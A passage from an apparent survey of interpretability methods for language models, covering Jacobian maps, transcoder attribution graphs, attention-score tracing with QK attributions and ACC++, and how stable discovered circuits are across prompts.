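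The map holds only at the exact input for which Golden computed it. In the one-input example, the frozen weight at x = 1.1 is 6.6 instead of 6, so the old map would give 6 × 1.1 = 6.6 when the output is 6.6 × 1.1 = 7.26. A ReLU network keeps the same effective weights until a unit switches on or off, but a transformer's frozen weights change continuously with the input. Golden points out that real prompts consist of separate tokens, so there may be little need for a map that works between them. But changing a word is a large step, and the old map can't be relied on to predict its effect.

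A map built for one prompt can still have a recognisable effect on another. Golden took the map from the start of a model up to an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the vectors of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the model's activations at that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. These are pilot results, but they make sense because the frozen gates and attention patterns came from the first phrase. The matrices therefore contain information about the prompt they were built for, as do the vectors they multiply.

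### From vectors to features

A map between token vectors doesn't show the intermediate steps by which a model reached its answer, even when the map has a few strong channels. Hidden units in a feed-forward layer are poor candidates for these steps, because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a substitute called a transcoder, which receives the same input as the layer and learns to imitate its output using many more units. A penalty keeps most of these units inactive on any one token. The units are called the transcoder's features, and many respond to something recognisable.

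Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, showed how transcoders also simplify the graph. Each feature has an input vector, which determines what activates it, and an output vector, which it adds to the layer's output. The dot product of an earlier feature's output vector and a later feature's input vector is the direct weight between them. For two features at the same token position, this weight is the same for every prompt. Between different positions, an attention head has to carry the signal, so the weight depends on the prompt. With the attention patterns fixed, the total input to every feature is a linear sum.

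Ge and colleagues proved that the contributions of all the starting nodes in such a graph add up exactly to the activity of the output being explained. A single contribution can exceed the total because others can be negative. For example, one feature in GPT-2 small was active inside square brackets. At the "3" in "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for the opening bracket contributed 314 per cent of the in-bracket feature's activity, and a feature for the closing bracket supplied most of the negative contribution that offset the excess.

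### Attribution graphs step by step

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed this approach into attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *Circuit Tracing*. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku, but on average only 88 and 235 features, respectively, were active on each token.

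Ameisen and colleagues first replace the feed-forward layers with these features. The resulting replacement model runs by itself, but its errors build up from layer to layer. To correct it for one prompt, they copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model and hold them fixed. They also measure the difference between the features' output and the true output of each feed-forward layer at each position, and add it back as a constant. This local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt, but only because of these corrections.

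The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the errors. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A_st = a_s w_st

where a_s is the activity of the source and w_st is the weight between the two, added up over every route through attention heads and the residual stream that doesn't pass through another feature.

Suppose two source features have activities of 3 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.25 to the same target. Their edges are the products, 1.5 and −0.5. If an error node adds 0.4, the target's total input is 1.4. A feature is active only when its input exceeds a threshold, and its activity then equals that input. With a threshold of 1, the target's activity is 1.4. Removing the first source would reduce the target's input to −0.1, which is below the threshold, so its activity would fall by 1.4 to zero, even though the edge is 1.5.

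Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They then add up the influence along routes of every length, as Wakhloo and Mizera did for neurons. They keep the nodes that account for roughly 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Because the method ignores signs, it keeps opposing routes that cancel. In the four-unit network from earlier, X would appear to influence Y strongly through both A and B, even when its total effect is zero.

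Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a route traced backwards from the output stops when it reaches one. They can dominate a graph when the text is unlike the data used to train the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show where the refusal began.

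### Testing a graph by intervention

One of the clearer graphs is of Haiku adding 36 and 59. One group of routes carries the last digits, 6 and 9, to features for sums that end in 5. Other routes carry the approximate size of the numbers. Together, these routes raise the score for 95.

To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of features in the original model. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit but the wrong last digit. This is good evidence that the two routes are partly separate. The wrong digit is harder to explain. Adding 9 to 9 would produce the 8, but reversing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would produce.

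They also ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts. They switched off each feature in a graph, recorded the change in later features, and compared it with the influence the graph predicted. The rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72.

Some of this agreement was almost certain in advance because the researchers kept attention patterns fixed during the interventions, as they had when building the graphs. With attention fixed, switching off a feature changes each feature directly connected to it by nearly the amount on the connecting edge. Indirect effects are the informative test. If A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A should also reduce C.

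Another test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the squared error was already about 40 per cent, and the differences grew over later layers. An attribution graph is therefore more reliable for effects over a few layers than for a long chain of causes.

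In experiments on particular prompts, the researchers often had to push features well beyond their normal range to change the answer, for example by setting them to several times their usual activity in the opposite direction. They also chose the layers where intervening had the greatest effect. These experiments are better evidence for the general roles of groups of features than for the exact edge weights.

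### Where the replacement model fails

Without the corrections for a particular prompt, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, features that reproduce a model's output exactly with the corrections can fail to do so without them.

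A replacement model can also reach the right answer through different steps from the original model's. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the signal from layer to layer, the shorter graph omits that process. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph did not.

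The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity helps to explain the answer. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the features for declining are inactive and so do not appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". The graphs don't show why attention heads attended where they did, either.

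Training the features also takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, avoid this training by tracing the model's original attention heads and feed-forward layers. Their method, UNPACK, works backwards from the predicted token and divides the credit at each component among the earlier components that contributed to it, including those that affected its attention scores.

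They tested the method on 100 sentences like that about John and Mary's trip to the store. In GPT-2 small, the name that correctly completes the sentence received the most credit in 97 per cent of cases. The repeated name received strong credit at its first appearance but not at its second, which fits earlier evidence that the model uses the repetition to rule that name out. The method needs only one run of the model. But rules for dividing credit are partly conventional, as with the two ways of freezing a product, and Chen and colleagues compared six versions of theirs.

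### Do different prompts give similar maps?

If maps from different prompts were nearly identical, one average map would work for all of them. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compared maps for individual layers. Their method steers a model by correcting its activations as it runs. It computes in advance how each layer should respond to a deviation from a target, and uses the same settings on every prompt, though the correction still depends on the activations the model produces. Reusing the settings works well only if the maps are similar. They used ordinary Jacobians, so their results describe responses to small changes, not the frozen maps.

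For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they computed 50 Jacobians and scored how closely the strongest channels of each pair lined up, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. Prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, gave more consistent scores, about 0.5 in the middle layers. Random matrices provided a baseline for alignment by chance.

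So the subject of the prompt seems to matter most in the middle layers, which are also where the maps matched least. However, the score compares only the directions in which the channels write, so two layers could respond to different inputs and still score high if they write along the same directions. Moderate differences between single layers may also grow as a signal passes through many of them, much as small changes in gain multiply along a route through several neurons.

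Averaging can be useful even when the maps differ. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged ordinary Jacobians over 1,000 prompts to build the "Jacobian lens". For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the last layer at the same position and all later positions. Multiplying an activation by its layer's average Jacobian and converting the result into word scores shows which words that activation tends to make the model produce.

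Gurnee and colleagues averaged Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes a general tendency to say something with its particular use in that prompt. The average is meant to keep only the general tendency. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens showed "halfway" and "done" among its top words, although neither appeared in the prompt or the answer. Gurnee and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they froze attention patterns while computing the Jacobians.

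### When an average misleads

An average map may resemble none of the maps that went into it. Suppose two channels have strengths of 4 and 1 on one prompt, and 1 and 4 on another. Each map has one dominant channel, but in their average both channels have a strength of 2.5. If a connection has a strength of 3 on half of all prompts and −3 on the other half, the average map shows no connection.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in four language models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. They computed Jacobians at eight positions in each of 96 texts, which included news, code, poems, recipes and Wikipedia articles in six languages, giving 768 matrices per model. Each matrix describes how a change in the middle layer would affect the last layer one token later. When they plotted the strengths of the 100 strongest channels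 of each matrix, the average matrix lay apart from the individual ones.

This is compatible with the similarity that Skifstad and colleagues found. They compared the directions of channels in single layers, while Ostrow and colleagues compared the strengths of channels across half a model. Channels can keep the same directions while their strengths change from prompt to prompt, as in the example with strengths of 4 and 1.

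Ostrow and colleagues also worked out which directions survive averaging. For a small change along a direction v, the strength in the average map is the product of three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first, a, is the average size of the effect. ρ_τ measures how consistent the effect is at different distances later in the text, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both run from 0 to 1. If a direction has an effect of 4 in three-quarters of contexts and −4 in the rest, ρ_c is 0.5. If ρ_τ is 1, the direction's strength in the average is 2, so a direction with a constant effect of 2.5 would rank above it.

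To test the theory, they trained small transformers to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. A second signal reversed the meaning of the evidence half the time for the first variable, one time in eight for the second, and never for the third. The average Jacobian ranked the three in the expected order. However, the transformers treated the first variable more consistently across contexts than the best possible predictor would. A network may therefore handle a context-dependent problem with steps that depend less on context than the problem does.

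These results limit what the lens can show about a single prompt. A word missing from its list may correspond to an activation that has a strong effect in this prompt but different effects in others. To find that effect, a researcher would have to compute the Jacobian for this prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues ran into a related problem when they tried to build one graph for all prompts from the fixed weights between features. Many of the largest weights joined apparently unrelated features. Even some extremely large positive weights joined features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Such weights probably have no effect on normal text.

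They then multiplied each fixed weight V_st by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here E denotes an average over many texts. If the two features are never active at the same time, the result is zero, however large V_st is. With this weighting, many more of the top connections made sense, but the weighted graph handles inhibition poorly. If one feature always silences another, their connection gets a weight of zero because they are never active together. For sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers instead kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible prompts, and most of the fixed connections among them were easy to interpret.

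## Tracing why attention moved and how circuits differ between prompts

An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns can show that a model copied a name from one token to another, but not why a head attended to that token, which is sometimes the main thing we want to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad".

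### From an attention score to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by taking the attention scores apart. A head's score is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where i is the position that attends (the query side) and j is the position it may attend to (the key side). They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large set, to describe the residual stream at both positions. If feature m has direction f_m and activity a_m on the query side, and feature n has direction f_n and activity a_n on the key side, the score becomes

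s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n a_m a_n (f_mᵀ W_QK f_n) + terms for the bias and the error

The bias is a constant that the autoencoder adds to every description, and the error is whatever the features miss. Each term in the sum is a QK attribution, the contribution of one pair of features to the score. The quantity in brackets comes from fixed weights, so if we ignore normalisation and the way some models encode position, a head has one fixed number for every pair of features. The prompt determines which pairs are active.

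For example, when a version of the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue", Haiku completes the second "Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate matches behind the attention to "Sue". A "Mary" feature on the query side matched a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles matched itself. "Mary" contributed little when paired with the aunt-and-uncle feature, so the head was making at least two comparisons at once. Suppose the first pair has activities of 2 and 1.5 and a fixed weight of 0.8, and the second has activities of 1 and 2 and a weight of 0.5. Multiplying each pair's activities by its weight gives attributions of 2.4 and 1.0, which add up to a score of 3.4. If the earlier text had been about Aunt Jane Sue, the first match would disappear and the score would fall to 1.0.

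Other researchers have looked for different units in the same attention scores. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. A score is high when query and key features line up within one of these parts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns pairs of features into readable rules. For example, a rule might be that "a" followed later by "b" makes a certain output feature more likely.

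### Which head carried an edge

A score is only worth explaining if the head did something that mattered, so Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer, head h contributes

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) × A_h

where v_s and v_t are the features' directions, W_OV is the head's own OV matrix, and A_h is its attention from the target's position to the source's. They call this the head loading. If a_s is 2, a_t is 1, and two heads have bracketed weights of 1 and 3 and attention of 0.9 and 0.2, the loadings are 1.8 and 1.2. The first head carried 60 per cent of what moved between the two tokens, even though the second has the larger fixed weight.

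This calculation is simple only because the two features are one layer apart. In the transcoder graphs described earlier, an edge can span many layers, and the signal can pass through one head or none at each layer. With 12 heads per layer, five layers allow 13⁵ = 371,293 routes. Placing features in the residual stream after every layer breaks each long route into single steps. The drawback is that edges through feed-forward layers, which were linear with transcoders, are now nonlinear, so they may be accurate only very close to the prompt in question.

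### Aunt Sally and a history question

Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to identify the small set of heads that carried "Sally" to the final token. The QK attributions suggested that these heads attended to names in general and, more strongly and specifically, to the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features on the "Sally" token only where these heads computed their attention scores, leaving what the heads would copy from "Sally" unchanged. Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. Because the intervention changed only the scores, this is good evidence that the features affected where the heads attended.

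The "Sally" token got its aunt feature from a second group of heads, which moved information from "Aunt" to "Sally". Their scores came mostly from a "first name" feature on the query side matching a "title before a name" feature on the key side, which is also active on words like "Mr." The two groups together form an induction circuit, but the match is broader than in the textbook version because it relies on a category and not only on an identical token. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an even looser match in a head that helps with rhyme. At the end of "gleam", the head attends back to the line break after "dream", and the features that contribute to its score include one for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line.

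Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku chose B. As with "Sally", the original graph had an edge from the letter "B" to the answer "B", which is correct but doesn't explain why the heads attended to B. The QK attributions showed that the heads carrying this edge attended more to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Part of this preference came from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the context. The preference was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B, and adding them to option A or C, changed Haiku's choice as this account predicts.

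The explanation does not establish how the model recognised 1945 as correct, which is what most people would want to know. In the graph, features for 1945 and for the end of the war appear to have combined to activate the "correct answer" features, but error nodes obscured what other tokens contributed.

### The same tokens through different heads

Another experiment shows why it can matter which head carries an edge. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether a banana is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out a banana's colour and compares it with the stated one, as they had expected it to. In both prompts, information moved from "banana" to the colour word, and much of it came from generic features for nouns. The source features differed slightly between the prompts, but this did not explain the different answers.

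The heads that carried the information did differ between the prompts. Together, the features for "banana" and "yellow" raised the attention scores of one group, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, and lowered those of another, the discordance heads. "Banana" and "red" did the opposite. When they attend to "banana", concordance heads write a feature for plausible properties, and discordance heads write one for statements that don't fit. In the yellow prompt, the researchers suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature in the queries of both groups. Attention to "banana" moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head from either group also changed the answer.

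The same heads responded in the same way to a sum. The concordance heads attended more strongly on "18+5=23", and the discordance heads did so on "18+6=23". The eigenvalues of a head's QK matrix, which depend only on the fixed weights, indicate whether the head tends to favour matches or mismatches between the two sides. They were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. Someone with only the weights could therefore guess a head's general role, but would need the prompt to know which group determines the answer.

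### Competition and compensation

QK attributions explain a single attention score, but how much a head attends to a token depends on how that token's score compares with the others. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens with scores of 5 and 3, which gives the first token 88 per cent of its attention. One pair of features adds 3 to both scores, and another adds 2 to the first score only. The pair that adds 3 ranks highest among the first token's attributions, but removing it leaves scores of 2 and 0, so the token still gets 88 per cent of the attention. Removing the pair that adds 2 leaves both scores at 3, and the token's share drops to 50 per cent.

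Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for every position, so they have the information needed to spot this, but they can't yet find the comparisons that matter without looking for them by hand. Their account of "Aunt Sally" also leaves out position. If a text mentions two aunts, the one mentioned more recently might have an advantage that the features do not explain.

To change Haiku's behaviour on the "Sally" prompt, the researchers had to alter between roughly 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to a token, heads in later layers start attending to it, which is known as the hydra effect. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by altering fewer than half as many. A head that seems unimportant when switched off alone may therefore have carried most of the information, with another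 head replacing it once it was off. The graph for a prompt describes the heads that carried the information in the original run, and an intervention can change which heads carry it.

### Tracing attention with ACC++

The ACC++ method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) includes the competition between tokens from the start. It identifies which earlier contributions a head would have to lose before it stopped attending to a given token. It needs one run of the model and no trained features.

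The method gets its units from the head's own weights. Singular value decomposition, which Golden used to split the detached Jacobian into channels, also splits a QK matrix. Each channel k has a query-side direction u_k, a key-side direction v_k and a strength σ_k, and the score is

s_ij = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)

The residual stream x_i is the sum of what the embedding and every earlier head and feed-forward layer wrote at that position. A candidate signal is what one of these components wrote along one channel. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (counting from layer 0) has 118 components before it and 64 channels, so there are 7,552 candidate signals on the query side alone.

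ACC++ then scores the candidates with a technique called integrated gradients. It imagines all the attention scores growing together from zero to their actual values and adds up each candidate's effect on attention along the way:

credit_c = ∫₀¹ p_j(t) (C_cj − Σ_k C_ck p_k(t)) dt

Here C_cj is what candidate c adds to the score of source j, and p_j(t) is the attention to j when the scores are at a fraction t of their final values. The bracket compares the candidate's contribution to source j with its average contribution to all sources, weighted by attention. In the example with scores of 5 and 3, a candidate that adds 3 to both gets a credit of 0. A candidate that adds 2 to only the first score gets 0.38, which equals the drop in attention from 0.88 to 0.50 caused by removing it.

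Next, ACC++ removes candidates in order of credit until the attention falls below a threshold. For most of their work on English prompts, Franco and colleagues set this at 2.5 times what each position would get if attention were even, which is 0.125 for a head that could attend to 20 positions. The removed candidates become edges of the graph. ACC++ repeats the search on the key side, and then for each earlier head that supplied a signal, until nothing is left to trace. The trace starts from the components that directly raise the score of the correct answer.

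The graphs are much smaller than those from an earlier method by Franco and Crovella, which used a simpler measure in place of softmax. The table gives average graph sizes for indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, like the one about John and Mary's trip to the store.

| Model | Nodes, earlier method | Edges, earlier method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC++ | Signals judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
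| GPT-2 small | 205 | 639 | 85 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 354 | 76 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 7,086 | 87 | 215 | 31% |

For the last column, Franco and colleagues collected the passages in which each signal was strongest and asked a language model to describe what they had in common. A second model then judged, for each of 20 of those passages and 20 random ones, whether the description fitted. A signal counted as interpretable if the second model accepted the description significantly more often for the strong passages than for the random ones. This is a fairly weak standard, and the judge's median accuracy was 70 per cent for GPT-2, 65 for Pythia and 60 for Gemma, where guessing would give 50. The first model had also used the 20 strong passages to write its description, so the test doesn't show that descriptions hold for new text. The share of interpretable signals falls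 from GPT-2 to Gemma, but with three models from different families we can't tell whether size is the reason.

ACC++ explains where heads attend, but when a feed-forward layer writes an important signal, the trace records the signal without continuing back to its cause. ACC++ therefore complements the transcoder graphs, which are most informative about feed-forward layers.

### Two orders of names

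Because ACC++ produces a graph from a single run, Franco and colleagues could trace thousands of prompts and compare the graphs. They wrote 3,000 IOI prompts with 15 wordings. The correct name came first in half of the prompts, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", and second in the rest, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". They traced the prompts that each model answered correctly, and measured the difference between two graphs as the share of their combined edges and channels that appeared in only one.

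GPT-2's graphs split cleanly into two groups by the order of the names, and wording made little difference within each group. Pythia's formed more and smaller groups that followed the wording, with no consistent split by order. Gemma's tended to split by order, but the boundary was blurred. So the three models are sensitive to different features of the same prompts, even though they give the same answers. The groups were also easier to separate when the comparison included the channels and not just the list of components, since two prompts can involve the same heads and still differ in what passes between them.

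For example, head 9.9 in GPT-2 (head 9 in layer 9) copies the correct name to the output for both orders. To see what directs it, Franco and colleagues chose the most typical graph from each group and compared the signals entering each head. Many were nearly the same. But the query-side signals entering head 9.9 had a negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions, and its key-side signals had a similarity close to zero.

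In the prompt about Jack and Kelly, four heads labelled "Kelly" as the second item of a parallel pair. Head 8.6 added a matching signal at the final "to", which made head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". In ordinary text, this signal is also strong at the "y" after an "x" in computer code, so it is not specific to names. In the prompt about Justin and Daniel, the correct name comes first, so the label would pick out the wrong person. Head 9.9 relied instead on vaguer signals about parallel or repeated structure. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that, in the same model, one direction in an earlier head's output specified whether to avoid the first or the second name.

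The comparison of head 9.9 relies on one typical prompt per group and on descriptions written by a language model, so the labels are less certain than the difference between the signals. Franco and colleagues tested signals like these by removing them. This substantially changed performance on IOI but left the residual stream almost the same, with a cosine similarity close to 0.99. Removing random signals had a much weaker effect.

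Pythia's sensitivity to wording has a more ordinary explanation in at least one case. "Commuting to the station" adds a "to" that the model has to distinguish from the "to" before the missing name. With that wording, head 4.5 also became active on the second "to" and marked it as the start of a noun phrase, so the graph grew to include this extra step.

### Four languages

Franco and colleagues also wrote a set of IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with the same four sentence patterns in each language. They traced mGPT, a multilingual model, on these prompts. Most of the same heads and feed-forward layers took part in every language. The graphs grouped first by the order of the names and then, within each order, by language. Some signals therefore seem to be shared across languages, and others specific to one.

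Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the other languages did. Across the six possible pairs of languages, the average difference between graphs correlated at 0.83 with the languages' difference in syntax and at 0.88 with how distantly related they are. The correlations were similar in Gemma, at 0.80 and 0.84, although its graphs grouped by language and not by the order of names. However, six pairs are very few, and in Gemma the differences between graphs didn't correlate significantly with four other kinds of linguistic distance, such as differences in sounds. The ranking of languages is plausible, but the main finding doesn't depend on it.

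In a static graph of components, the four languages would look almost identical. An experimenter who found the same head important in French and English might expect an intervention that works in one language to work in the other. Switching off the whole head would probably work in both, but adding a particular signal to its input might not.

### How much of the variation is noise?

The graphs for two prompts can differ because the model behaves differently on them or because the method makes different mistakes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured both for edge attribution patching, a widely used family of methods.

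These methods compare a prompt with a corrupted version of it, such as one with different names. In the exact test, a researcher reruns the original prompt with one edge set to the value it had on the corrupted prompt, and the edge's score is the change in the model's output. This takes two runs per edge per prompt, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 100 prompts need about 6.5 million runs. Edge attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating each score as the change in the edge's value multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that value.

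Méloux and colleagues calculated exact edge scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its average. At that ratio, an edge with an average effect of 0.4 would typically vary by 0.2 in either direction. The same pair of prompts always gives the same score, so the variation is not measurement error, though some of it reflects the choice of corrupted prompt. The variation is direct evidence that effective connections in a language model change with the input, even among prompts that pose the same kind of problem.

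With the approximate method, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Méloux and colleagues describe this as noise on top of the real variation. But in their figures, the approximate scores were generally smaller and less spread out than the exact ones, which suggests that the ratio of standard deviation to average rose because the average shrank proportionally more. That could happen if derivatives underestimate large effects, as one did in the earlier induction-head example.

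To find a circuit for a task, researchers usually average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages. Méloux and colleagues repeated this with changed sets of prompts and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of equal size with 72 per cent of their edges in common have an index of 0.56. The table covers the models and tasks for which they report all three kinds of change. In the Greater-Than task, a model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

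| Task and model | Same prompts, resampled at random | New prompts of the same kind | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Resampling changed the circuits more than new or reworded prompts did, which is odd because it reuses the same prompts, leaving some out and repeating others. Something else probably differed between the experiments. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with the full model 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for those from new or reworded prompts. The low figures in the first column may therefore come partly from circuits that matched the model poorly. Some of the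 Llama circuits also had as few as three edges, so swapping a single edge greatly changes the index.

The choice of method mattered at least as much. Méloux and colleagues found a Greater-Than circuit of 28 edges in the Instruct model with one group of settings, and one of 10 edges with another. Their overlap score of 0.086 means the two circuits shared three edges, yet each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts. A circuit that performs well is therefore not always the only one that would. In GPT-2 small, however, a few edges recurred often. Of the 464 edges that appeared at least once across 330 circuits found with varied settings, seven appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if resampling gives an average index above 0.8.

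### Circuits for a single question

Averaging hides differences between prompts, but working with a single prompt makes errors in the scores harder to detect. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, looked for the edges behind a model's answer to one question. They measured how well a circuit reproduced the answer with

1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|, 1)

Each term is the strength of the preference for the correct answer. "Model" is the full model's preference, "circuit" is the circuit's, and "corrupted" is the full model's preference on the corrupted question. If these are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the circuit scores 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

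On IOI, a 1,000-edge circuit that Wu and Barez built from a single prompt scored below 0.5 on average. They then built circuits from nine other prompts in the dataset and tested them on the first one, and sometimes one of these reproduced the answer better than the prompt's own circuit did. This should rarely happen if the edge scores are accurate, so it is strong evidence of estimation error. Wu and Barez attribute the error to noisy derivatives and to scoring each edge separately. If two edges can substitute for each other, both may get a low score even though removing both would change the answer.

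To fix this, they built a circuit from the question and from each of several paraphrases, then kept whichever worked best on the original. For questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, a circuit with 1.3 per cent of a Llama model's edges then scored about 0.6. Circuits built from the original question alone needed about 52 per cent of the edges to reach that score. Most of the apparent complexity of these circuits therefore came from the method used to find them.

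The best of ten circuits could match the model by chance, because the measure compares only one number. Wu and Barez checked for this in two ways. For one IOI prompt, they compared the 500-edge circuits from the different prompts and found 66 edges in all of them. Another 23 were in every circuit except the one the prompt itself produced. They also took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small relied on gender stereotypes, and switched off the gender-related features they found in the best and worst circuits for each. The gap between the scores for the two genders fell by an average of 0.81 with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst. The best circuits better identified what the model was using, but because the circuits compared for the IOI prompt shared only 66 of their 500 edges, most of any one circuit remains uncertain.

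### One edge at several positions

Some differences between circuits come from how methods define an edge. Most automatic methods treat a connection between two components as one edge for the whole text, although the model applies it separately at each token. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors this can cause. If an edge scores 100 at one token and −100 at another, the scores sum to zero and the edge drops out of the circuit. An edge with a small effect at many tokens can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token.

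Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They ranked the edges with and without cancellation between positions, and 17 per cent of the edges in the top 1 per cent differed. When they used the same method on different samples of prompts, only 4 per cent differed. The second problem was about as large as the first. The cancellation shows that the same connection can push towards the answer at one word of a sentence and against it at another, so its effective strength changes within a prompt as well as between prompts.

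They then scored each edge separately at each position, and found circuits that matched the model's answers with far fewer edges. To line up positions across prompts of different lengths, they had a language model divide each prompt into labelled parts, such as the subject of the sentence. Circuits based on these labels worked about as well as those based on labels written by people, as long as the language model was also told which tokens most affected the answer.

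The groups that Franco and colleagues found are unlikely to be noise of the kinds described here. ACC++ does not average over prompts or use corrupted versions of them, and random errors would not sort GPT-2's graphs by the order of two names. But the method uses a threshold that depends on the number of tokens. Prompts with the same wording tend to have the same length and therefore the same threshold, which could make their graphs look more alike than they are. Changing the order of the names doesn't change the length, so the threshold can't explain the split in GPT-2. It might explain a little of the grouping by wording in Pythia, though GPT-2's graphs showed no such grouping and their thresholds were set in the same way.

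## Does a static weight graph underdetermine computation?

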